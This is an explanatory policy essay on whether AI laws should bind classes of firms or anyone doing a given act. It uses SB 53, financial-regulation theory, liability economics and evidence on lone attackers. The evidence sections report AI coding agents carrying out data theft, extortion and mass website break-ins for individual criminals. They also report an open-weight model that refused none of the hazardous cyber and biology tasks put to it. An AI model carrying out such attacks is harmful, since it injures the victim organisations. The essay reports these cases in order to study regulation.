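# Regulating by type of actor or by activity when AI empowers individuals

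## The two ways of deciding whom a law binds

A law can define whom it binds by type of actor or by activity. An actor-based rule places duties on a defined class of persons or firms, such as banks, licensed pharmacists or companies above a certain size. An activity-based rule places duties on anyone who does a defined thing. Most legal systems use both, and financial regulators have long disagreed about which to rely on more. Artificial intelligence raises the same question in a new setting, because AI models now let one person or a small team do things that used to require an institution, and a law addressed to institutions may not cover them at all.

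The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration applies an actor-based rule when it partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain logs of injuries and illnesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor, gives this example. The same ladder is as dangerous in a shop of nine people as in a shop of ninety, but only the larger shop has to keep the full log. A speed limit is activity-based because it binds anyone who drives, whether a haulage company's employee or a teenager in a borrowed car.

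A capability-based rule applies because of what a tool or model can do, regardless of who makes or holds it. The US limit on lead in children's products works similarly. It allows at most 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach, and it applies equally to a global toymaker and a one-person workshop because the lead does the same harm in either toy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares this limit to a law that would cover AI models according to their scores on tests of finding software vulnerabilities. Like activity-based rules, capability-based rules ignore who the actor is, but they can apply earlier, before anyone has used the tool.

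Writers on finance and AI usually say "entity-based" instead of the plainer "actor-based", and "entity-based" has two meanings in finance. Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019), in *Regulating Entities and Activities*, sort rules by whom they cover. Some rules bind designated firms, and others bind everyone who engages in a risky transaction. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in the Bank for International Settlements paper *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, sort rules by what they constrain. They call a rule activity-based if it constrains one activity taken alone, and entity-based if it constrains a combination of activities inside a firm. A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based in this sense because it ties the bank's funding to its lending.

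A cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house can be activity-based in one meaning and actor-based in the other. Borio and colleagues class the cap as activity-based because it concerns only that type of lending. They add that in practice such caps may apply only to banks, which leaves other lenders free to exceed them. A cap that applies only to banks is actor-based in its coverage, which is what matters for the question of whom a law binds.

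### Triggers and duties

A law's trigger is the fact that brings a person or firm under it, and its duties are what it then requires of them. Legislators choose the two separately, and much confusion in AI policy comes from treating them as one choice.

A trigger often contains a threshold, meaning a number such as annual revenue, spending or training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts the quantities that an AI law might count into four groups:

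- facts about the developer, such as its number of employees
- the cost of building the model, in money or computation
- properties of the model, such as test scores
- the model's impact, such as how many people use it

These quantities become measurable at different times. A developer can estimate its computing needs before training starts, but it can get test scores only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. The choice of trigger therefore limits which duties a law can impose. For example, a duty to take precautions during training cannot sensibly depend on the number of users.

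During training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model produces useful output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A recurring figure in US law is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running without pause would need nearly four months. Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for capability because they can count it early.

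A law could also refer to capability more directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of leading AI companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance across a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. An unaltered model can drop out of that class because competitors improve. The proposal notes that regulators more often use computing power, revenue or expenditure.

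The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) shows how a law can combine a trigger of one kind with duties of another. Its trigger is a fact about a model, that its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. A person or firm that has trained, or begun to train, such a model is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

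Many of those further duties concern how the firm is run. A large frontier developer must publish a document describing, among other things, its internal governance and how it protects unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or its own staff. It must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. These are features of the company rather than of a model, so a company could have a harmless model and a terrible reporting channel, or the reverse.

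Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, described this combination a few months before the governor signed SB 53. They saw it as a possible halfway step toward the design they preferred, in which the trigger is also a fact about the firm. Their sample wording for that trigger covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A law with such a trigger could still impose duties about models. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss requiring the firm to publish an up-to-date statement of how each model it offers to the public is supposed to behave.

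Activity-based triggers combine just as easily with actor-based ones. House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025, had a trigger based on use, since it applied to AI systems that make decisions affecting people's access to things like insurance, education and jobs. But the bill left out small businesses, so the size of the actor mattered too. Its duties consisted largely of writing risk plans and impact assessments.

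Keeping the two parts distinct makes criticism easier to judge. Evidence that 10^26 operations is a poor measure of danger is a reason to change SB 53's trigger, but it does not weaken the case for protecting employees who report dangers.

The choice of trigger is still open. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the design choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into effect.

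### The gaps that each kind of rule leaves

Whether a law binds types of actor or types of activity, some conduct falls outside it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2014) examined this problem in a chapter on shadow banking, which is roughly bank-like business outside the regular banking system. The chapter contains a grid of three entity types and four activity types. The version below shows what happens if one rule covers entity type E2 and another covers activity A3.

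| | Activity A1 | Activity A2 | Activity A3 | Activity A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entity E1** | no rule | no rule | activity rule | no rule |
| **Entity E2** | entity rule | entity rule | both rules | entity rule |
| **Entity E3** | no rule | no rule | activity rule | no rule |

If only the entity rule exists, the regulator loses sight of activity A3 when it moves from E2 to E1, as the IMF points out, although the business is the same. A rule on A3 would catch that move, but on its own it fails when the firms switch to A2, which has a similar economic result under a different description. Even with both rules in force, six of the twelve cells have no rule.

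Croatia is an example of business moving between types of firm. In 2003 the authorities capped the growth of bank credit, and it slowed. Leasing companies' loans and financial leases grew by more than 100 percent that year and by more than 40 percent in each of the next two. The authorities did not extend the cap to the funding of leasing companies until 2007, according to the IMF. The timing is hard to explain unless borrowers the banks turned away went to leasing companies, though it does not prove that all of them did.

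The opposite gap could arise in computing, where a law against selling software that breaks into other people's machines would not cover someone who rents out access to it or gives it away.

The IMF recommended covering both entities and activities and defining each broadly. An entity rule should cover a whole sector, so that business cannot move to similar firms outside the rule. An activity rule should cover a cluster of similar activities, such as all lending that depends on short-term funding, not just lending funded by one instrument. However, broad definitions also bring in more people who pose little risk.

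### Why a list of firms used to be enough

Despite this obvious weakness, actor-based rules have served well in many fields. Running a nuclear reactor, a bank or a chemical works took money, trained staff and premises. Few organisations had all of these, so a law that bound only those organisations still covered nearly everyone who could cause the harm.

The shortcut had other advantages for the regulator. A firm with premises has an address to inspect, records, managers who can answer questions, and assets it does not want to lose. Government inspectors can watch nuclear plants continuously, under site-specific operating licences, partly because there are so few plants.

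Training the most advanced AI models is still mostly the work of a few firms with large budgets. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US firms at the frontier at five to ten, with costs of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars per system. They argue that a high spending threshold directs scarce government expertise to those firms and spares start-ups the paperwork. A law that covers only the training of frontier models can therefore still define whom it binds by type of actor.

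But anyone with a subscription can use a model that cost a great deal of money to build, without owning any of the equipment. Some developers also release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Unlike someone who has downloaded the weights, a subscriber still depends on a supplier that can refuse a request or close an account.

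AI therefore weakens the link between being a large organisation and being able to do what large organisations do. In Croatia, lending moved from one kind of established firm to another, whereas AI adds new rows to the grid for people who previously could not carry out the activity at all. How far this has already happened, and for which dangerous acts, is an empirical question.

The drafters and advocates of actor-based AI laws recognize this difficulty. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature stated that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules on large developers may not be adequate if highly dangerous capabilities spread widely. They would keep such rules for the risks particular to the frontier, but admit they have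 no very good answer for everything behind it.

### Four actors to try a rule on

Four hypothetical actors help show how the triggers differ. Two are laboratories that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The other two have capabilities they did not pay to create.

| Actor | Description | Under SB 53 | Under a trigger of 1 billion dollars in AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab A** | 20 billion dollars in revenue; trains above 10^26 operations | Large frontier developer, with the full set of duties | Almost certainly covered |
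| **Lab B** | No revenue; spent 3 billion dollars on AI development in the year; trains above 10^26 operations | Frontier developer, with fewer duties | Covered |
| **Firm C** | Twelve people adapting an open-weight model; 4 million dollars in revenue | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Person D** | One individual with a subscription or a downloaded model | Not covered | Not covered |

Lab B may have a model as powerful as Lab A's, but it has sold nothing. It can therefore fall below a revenue threshold, whereas a spending trigger treats the two labs alike. Unless an affiliate's revenue puts Lab B over the threshold, SB 53 requires it to publish basic information about each new model and to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It does not have to publish the fuller account of how it manages catastrophic risk.

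Firm C's position depends on how SB 53 defines its terms. Suppose the model Firm C adapts took more than 10^26 operations to train. The original training run counts toward whether a model is a frontier model, so Firm C may well have one. But a frontier developer must itself have used that much computing power, or intend to, and Firm C has used a tiny fraction of it.

Person D falls outside both triggers because meeting them costs too much, not because they exclude individuals. SB 53 uses the word "person", and the sample wording from Ball and Ramakrishnan expressly includes individuals.

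A capability-based rule would sort the four differently. One example is a duty to secure any model that scores above a set level on tests of finding software vulnerabilities. It would bind both labs if their models reach that level, and Firm C if its adapted model does. It would bind Person D only if they download the model, because a model used by subscription stays on the supplier's machines, so the supplier has the duty.

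A plain ban on breaking into other people's computers binds all four from the day it takes effect, and nobody has to count revenue or operations to apply it. But the ban doesn't give the authorities a list of names, so they may first hear of Person D when a victim complains.

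## Finding out who can now cause the harm

Whether a law needs to bind someone like Person D depends on the harm. One person using AI can now break into dozens of ordinary companies, but the evidence so far does not show that one untrained person using AI can produce a dangerous virus. A drafter who treats both as one problem of "empowered individuals" will write a rule that is too narrow for break-ins or needlessly broad for biology.

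The drafter's first task is therefore to list, for each harm, who could cause it before, who can cause it now, and what those people still depend on, such as a subscription, a downloaded model, rented computing power or a laboratory. The list should include these dependencies because a supplier can refuse to serve a customer who is unknown to any authority.

### Break-ins by one person

Skilled individuals broke into computer systems long before AI. The drafter needs to know whether AI lets one person attack many more victims at once, and whether it lets people without that skill attack at all. There is some evidence of both.

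In the summer of 2025, a hacker using Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, stole data from at least 17 organisations within about a month and demanded money from them. An agent is a model that carries out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the case. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the victims included government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

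Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that a single individual could now do what might once have taken a team, according to the news site OODA Loop. Klein was talking about sophisticated attackers, so the case shows that one capable person can replace several, not that anyone can do it.

A case from June 2026 comes closer to the stronger claim. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a beginner who breached 14 companies by giving vague instructions to Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The agents did most of the work, but the beginner left serious gaps in the operation, so the agents seem to have supplied technical skill without an experienced criminal's caution.

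By October, a security researcher had watched one hacker use AI agents to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies over a couple of weeks, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026). Researchers put the cost of the campaign at about $5,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars*, 2026), which is less than $50 per company.

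In another case, from September, an attacker's agents collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). This case is less useful here because the article calls the attacker a financially motivated "actor", a word security writers use for groups as well as individuals.

A drafter cannot use these cases to estimate how common such attacks are. The public hears of them because a supplier or a researcher happened to be watching, and investigators usually have to infer from digital traces how many people were involved. However, a few well-documented cases are enough to show that one person can carry out such an attack, which is what the drafter has to establish first.

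Controlled tests give a better idea of the limits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and measures how far a model gets in attacking them without human help. One of these imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading commercial model until step 11 and then stalled.

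The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be harder to break into. AISI has since built new networks with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open-weight model, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three of them. Neither model completed the hardest network. A lone attacker with a good model is therefore a proven danger to organisations with ordinary defences, but not yet to the best-defended ones.

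### Why the statistics look calmer than the cases

If many individuals had gained this ability, one might expect a surge in successful attacks. The security firm VulnCheck tracks a related measure, the number of publicly recorded software flaws that attackers exploit. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, largely because AI is good at finding them. But the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

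VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* gives first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of the year, which gave the ratio of 1.4 percent, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. Attackers had used only 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI tools. They also did not get faster overall, exploiting roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

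These figures are good evidence that not every newly found flaw is soon exploited, but weaker evidence about how many people can attack. The share of published flaws that were exploited fell mainly because the number published grew so fast. The Next Web points out that published flaws rose 45 percent from the previous six months, while exploited flaws also rose, by 10 percent.

VulnCheck also counts flaws rather than victims. If one person uses a single flaw against a hundred companies, its total goes up by one at most. If the person uses stolen passwords instead, the total may not go up at all.

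The detailed figures also stop in June. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argued that the cyber risks of AI began to materialise in October, which became known as "Black October" after a run of serious disclosures. But Lambert cautioned that reports of strain on emergency response teams could mean that the system was working, and that thefts from cryptocurrency firms are a poor indicator because that industry has always suffered them.

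### What a large budget still buys

Some of the most impressive AI results of 2026 required work on a scale that individuals can't match. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

AISI's costs give a rough sense of how expensive such an effort is. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and AISI allowed each attack on its simulated network up to 100 million tokens. A run of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Ten thousand such runs would cost $850,000, which very few individuals could pay. OpenAI's costs may have been quite different, since its agents were doing other work and ran on its own machines.

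People who will accept a weaker model face a much lower barrier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, performed considerably worse on the simulated network, but the same run cost an estimated $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2. Ten thousand runs would cost about $12,000.

Many harmful acts do not need thousands of agents. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* that an open-weight model could produce working attacks on a web browser for roughly $1,000 each. A drafter should therefore ask what it costs to cause a particular harm, because the cost of the most spectacular AI project is a poor guide to that.

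### Biology and the need for a laboratory

In the hacking cases, the agents could carry out the act themselves. But when a model gives advice about biology, somebody still has to do the laboratory work, so it is important to test people rather than models.

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

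The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent to succeed with AI and 12 percent without it, so both groups found the work much harder than predicted.

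AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish.

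Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people or helped them substantially.

The success rates of 5.2 and 6.6 percent don't justify dismissing the biological risk, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time.

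The trial may also understate how much AI can help now. It ended in August 2025, and models have improved a lot since. The participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. On the other hand, the trial made the job easier than it would be for a real offender. It provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and it simplified some tasks. It also split the work into separate exercises, so nobody had to carry out a project from start to finish.

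Trained people matter as well as novices. A trained biologist can often tell when a model's answer is wrong, and Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why AI seems to help experienced researchers more. If so, AI would first expand what trained individuals can do outside an institution, which a study of novices cannot measure.

A later test by the non-profit SaferAI examined a model rather than the people who use it. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading commercial models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the hazardous ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusals by commercial models are therefore no longer much of an obstacle to getting advice, though the need for a laboratory, materials and manual skill still makes that advice hard to act on.

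### Lawful work by very small firms

A drafter also needs to know what individuals and small firms do lawfully with the same tools, because a broad rule will bind them too. The number of people who start companies alone is weak evidence of this, because they do so for many reasons and a one-person company may have ten customers or a million.

Testing how much of an organisation's work a model can take over is more informative. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and data tools. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee would and had one attempt per task.

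None of the models reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The best commercial models did well on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis, but were worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks. So one person can hand over much of an office's routine work, but still has to judge the quality of the results. The test covered one organisation with demanding standards, and a business selling simpler products might not need to check the work as closely.

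Price does little to keep small users out. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens through its developer (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A sole trader can buy access at that price without hiring anyone, so a firm's headcount is becoming a poorer guide to how much good or harm it can do.

### How long a capability depends on its supplier

Closing accounts prevents little harm once people can download an equally capable model. Lawmakers can therefore rely on suppliers for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, which developers offer only as a service.

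*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that open-weight models generally trail closed ones by about three months. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of AI capability and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. A closed model had reached that score 93 days earlier.

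The lag of open-weight models behind the best closed models changes daily. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on November 4, the lag was 64 days, and it then grew by a day every day because nobody published a better open-weight model. An average over several releases is steadier. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used Epoch AI's index to calculate an average lag of four months since the start of the year.

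In cybersecurity, open-weight models lag further behind closed ones. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of Epoch AI's index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cybersecurity tests. Most of these measure how well a model can write code that exploits a known flaw. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on this index, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Closed models had scored 157 in March and 162 in April, so the lag is six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

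AISI's figures show that the lag can vary even within cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on the simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than short tasks.

A general average can hide a large gap in one skill. If a closed model scores 70 on each of ten tests, an open-weight model can match its average by scoring 74 on nine of them and only 34 on the tenth, hacking. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a similar gap. By Raschka's method it was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 percent in a British and American government assessment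 of its hacking ability, while leading US models averaged 76.2 percent.

Developers can also create such gaps on purpose. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, said it had cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro did as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks, so weakening a model in one skill may not make it much less useful to an attacker.

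The measured lag of open models also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. A drafter who relies on public tests could therefore think a capability has spread before it has.

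People who download a model may still depend on a supplier to run it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most individuals would have to rent machines from a company that sells computing power, and that company may not know what they are running.

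Smaller models eventually remove that dependency as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and a comparable model was available for download five months later. If the estimate also holds for hacking, someone could run a model with similar hacking abilities at home by about the middle of 2027.

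### The drafter's list

The table applies the evidence to five harms or sources of harm.

| Harm | Who could cause it before | Who can cause it now | What they still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Break-ins and extortion at organisations with ordinary defences** | Criminal teams and some highly skilled individuals | One person, sometimes with little skill | A subscription, or a downloaded model and usually rented computing power |
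| **Break-ins at the best-defended organisations** | State agencies and the strongest criminal groups | Probably the same groups | Expert staff as well as the best models |
| **Production of a dangerous virus** | Trained scientists with a laboratory | Mostly the same people, though AI may help novices with single tasks | A laboratory, materials and manual skill |
| **Misuse that needs thousands of leading agents at once** | Large institutions, using human staff | Wealthy companies and governments | A very large computing budget |
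| **Dangers from training a frontier model** | A few large developers | A few large developers | Specialised chips, expert staff and hundreds of millions of dollars |

Only the first harm, break-ins, has clearly spread to individuals, so a law that binds only large organisations would miss the people who now commit them. For the other four, a well-defined class of organisations still covers most of those who could cause the harm. Other harms need separate rows in the table, including the use of AI to identify people from scattered data, which is a matter for privacy law.

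Each row also needs a date. The biology row is the least reliable, because the only large trial behind it tested models from mid-2025. If a new trial with current models found that many more novices could finish the core tasks, a rule covering only established laboratories would no longer be enough, and the companies that sell laboratory materials would matter much more.

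## Choosing whether the duty follows the actor or the act

Once drafters know who can cause a harm, they must decide whether to put the duty on a class of actors or on everyone who does the act. Economists and lawyers have proposed several tests for making this choice. Applied to AI, these tests favour duties on developers for harms that come from how a developer runs its business, and rules about acts for harms that anyone with a model can cause. But a rule about acts may do little to deter individuals if the only penalty is more money than they could ever pay.

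### Where the failure starts

Borio and colleagues propose that financial regulators constrain an activity if it can fail while the firms doing it stay sound, and constrain a firm if its failure would cause the activity to fail. They count any disruption to a firm's functioning that could affect financial stability as a failure, not just insolvency.

Borio and colleagues add a second condition for activity rules: the regulator must be able to control the activity effectively by regulating it in isolation. Bank lending often does not meet this condition. A bank that funds thirty-year loans with money its depositors can withdraw tomorrow is fragile because of the combination, so a rule about the loans alone would not address that fragility.

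The test needs some adjustment for AI, because financial regulators want to keep useful activities such as payments going, whereas much AI law is meant to stop things that only the offender wants, such as break-ins. The equivalent question for AI is whether the harm could happen even if every developer were well run.

For break-ins by Person D, the individual with a subscription or a downloaded model, the duty should follow the act because two conditions hold. First, even if Lab A is solvent, guards its models and vets its staff, Person D could still use a model from somewhere else to attack a company. Second, legislators can prohibit breaking into computers without mentioning anything else the offender does.

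The theft of Lab A's unreleased model is different because it starts with poor security inside a firm. A rule about what the thief does with the model would apply too late. The same is true of a breakdown at a developer when hospitals and banks rely on its model every day. Similarly, Borio and colleagues consider rules on payments a natural starting point for regulating large technology companies that offer payment services, but generally insufficient, because the collapse of such a company would interrupt many services at once.

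Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case that resembles the fragile bank. A developer has a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some. Using the two together could create serious risks that neither model poses alone. A regulator would have to look at the developer as a whole to notice those risks.

### Deterring harm before or after it happens

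Lawmakers can require precautions in advance, or they can make people pay damages afterwards. The Harvard economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two and found that the choice depends on four things:

- whether the authorities or the people creating a risk know more about it
- whether those people could pay in full for the harm
- whether they might escape being sued
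- how much each system costs to administer

Whether a law relies on liability or on precautions required in advance affects whom it binds. Liability normally follows the act, so anyone who causes the harm may have to pay, and nobody needs a list of names beforehand. Precautions required in advance are only as good as the checks on them, and an authority can check a short list of firms much more easily than the general public.

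Differences in knowledge are a reason to use liability for Lab A and rules set in advance for Person D. Lab A knows more about its models than any government office does, so officials who tried to prescribe its precautions in detail would often get them wrong. Shavell argues in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that the state must know a precaution's cost and effectiveness to set it well, but only has to measure the harm to impose strict liability. Person D, however, may know very little. Someone who gives an agent a vague instruction may not realise what the agent could do to other people's computers, and with a clear rule in advance they would at least know what to avoid.

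### The judgment-proof case

The threat of damages deters only people who have assets to lose. A person is judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident costing $100,000 like one costing $30,000, because they lose everything either way.

Suppose someone wants to run an AI agent on a task that has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 million of damage to other people's systems. Testing the agent and restricting its access would cost $40,000 and cut the probability to 0.2 percent. Expected harm (the probability multiplied by the damage) would fall from $100,000 to $20,000. The precautions are worth taking because they cost $40,000 and reduce expected harm by $80,000.

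Shavell writes the total cost to society as *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of harm at that level of care, and *h* is the size of the harm. A person whose assets *y* are less than *h* cares about *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, since *y* is the most they can lose. Person D has $100,000 in assets, so the precautions reduce their expected payment from $1,000 to $200. Person D will not spend $40,000 to save $800.

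The table assumes that courts always find whoever is responsible and that Firm C, the twelve-person company adapting an open-weight model, has $4.5 million in assets.

| Who bears the cost | Expected cost without care | Expected cost with care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Society** | $100,000 | $60,000 | Care is worthwhile |
| **Lab A** | $100,000 | $60,000 | Takes care |
| **Firm C** | $45,000 | $49,000 | Does not take care |
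| **Person D** | $1,000 | $40,200 | Does not take care |

Anyone with less than $5 million would skip the precautions, which includes nearly all individuals and many small companies.

These figures assume strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, someone who took proper care pays nothing. Firm C would then take care, because the precautions cost $40,000 and its expected liability without them is $45,000. Shavell therefore finds the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence. But switching to negligence only lowers the dividing line from $5 million to $4 million, which makes no difference to Person D.

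Having few assets also affects whether people start a risky activity at all. If running the agent is worth $5,000 to Person D, they will run it, because they expect to pay only $1,000 in damages, even though the expected loss to society is $100,000.

Compulsory insurance could help if the insurer could see the precautions. It would then charge about $20,000 with them and $100,000 without, so Person D would gain by spending the $40,000. An insurer that could not see them would charge the same either way, and Person D would have even less reason to be careful than without insurance. Few people in this position would insure voluntarily, since 99 percent of the premium would cover losses they would never have paid.

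Large firms can be judgment-proof too, if the harm is large enough. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Suppose Lab A has $50 billion in assets and might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A precaution that cut the probability from 1 percent to 0.2 percent would be worth $8 billion to society but only $400 million to Lab A. Lab A would refuse to pay $1 billion for it. So Lab A's ability to pay is a reason to rely on damages for its ordinary accidents, but not for the catastrophic risks that frontier AI laws mainly address.

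### What criminal penalties add

Prison is a threat even to people with no money, and Shavell includes criminal liability among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem. But prison is costly to impose, and in the example the threat would have to be very severe. The precautions cost Person D $40,000 and reduce the probability of harm by 0.8 percentage points. Even if every harmful incident led to a conviction, the total punishment would have to seem as bad as losing $5 million before the precautions were worth taking. If only one incident in ten led to a conviction, it would have to seem as bad as losing $50 million.

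Legislators could instead make it an offence to run the agent without the precautions, whether or not anything goes wrong. The penalty could then be much smaller. If the authorities caught half of all offenders, a fine of $80,000 would be enough, and Person D could pay it. If they caught one in a hundred, the fine would have to be $4 million. Punishing carelessness before it does harm therefore works only where the authorities monitor for it.

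The hacker who extorted 17 organisations acted deliberately rather than carelessly, and a criminal ban suits deliberate attacks better than damages do. It also makes clear that nobody may carry them out. But a ban deters only people who expect the police to find them, so it won't stop a first attack by anyone else.

### Escaping suit and the cost of watching

The chance of escaping suit also affects wealthy firms. If Lab A expected to face a claim for only 40 percent of the harm it caused, the precautions in the example would save it $32,000, so it would not spend $40,000 on them. A court could correct this by raising damages to $25 million, since 40 percent of $25 million is $10 million. Shavell recommends this kind of increase for harms that are easy to conceal. Higher damages would not affect Person D, who cannot pay even the original $10 million.

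There are good reasons to require precautions from Person D in advance. Person D may not understand the risk, cannot pay for the harm and may never face a claim. But the administrative cost counts heavily against doing so. A liability system costs money only when harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid whether or not it does, and there are millions of people like Person D. The central difficulty with regulating empowered individuals is that the people for whom damages work worst are also the hardest to supervise.

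Lab A is the easier case. It is one of a handful of firms, and the harms at issue may exceed what it could pay, so requiring it to take precautions in advance is useful and affordable, provided the regulator can learn enough to choose sensible ones.

### The argument for regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on frontier AI should mainly cover large developers, rather than particular models or uses. Much of their case rests on risks that have little to do with any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from a foreign government, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check on its own management. A developer might also use a powerful model privately, for instance to trade on financial markets, and the danger would then depend partly on the staff and other systems around the model.

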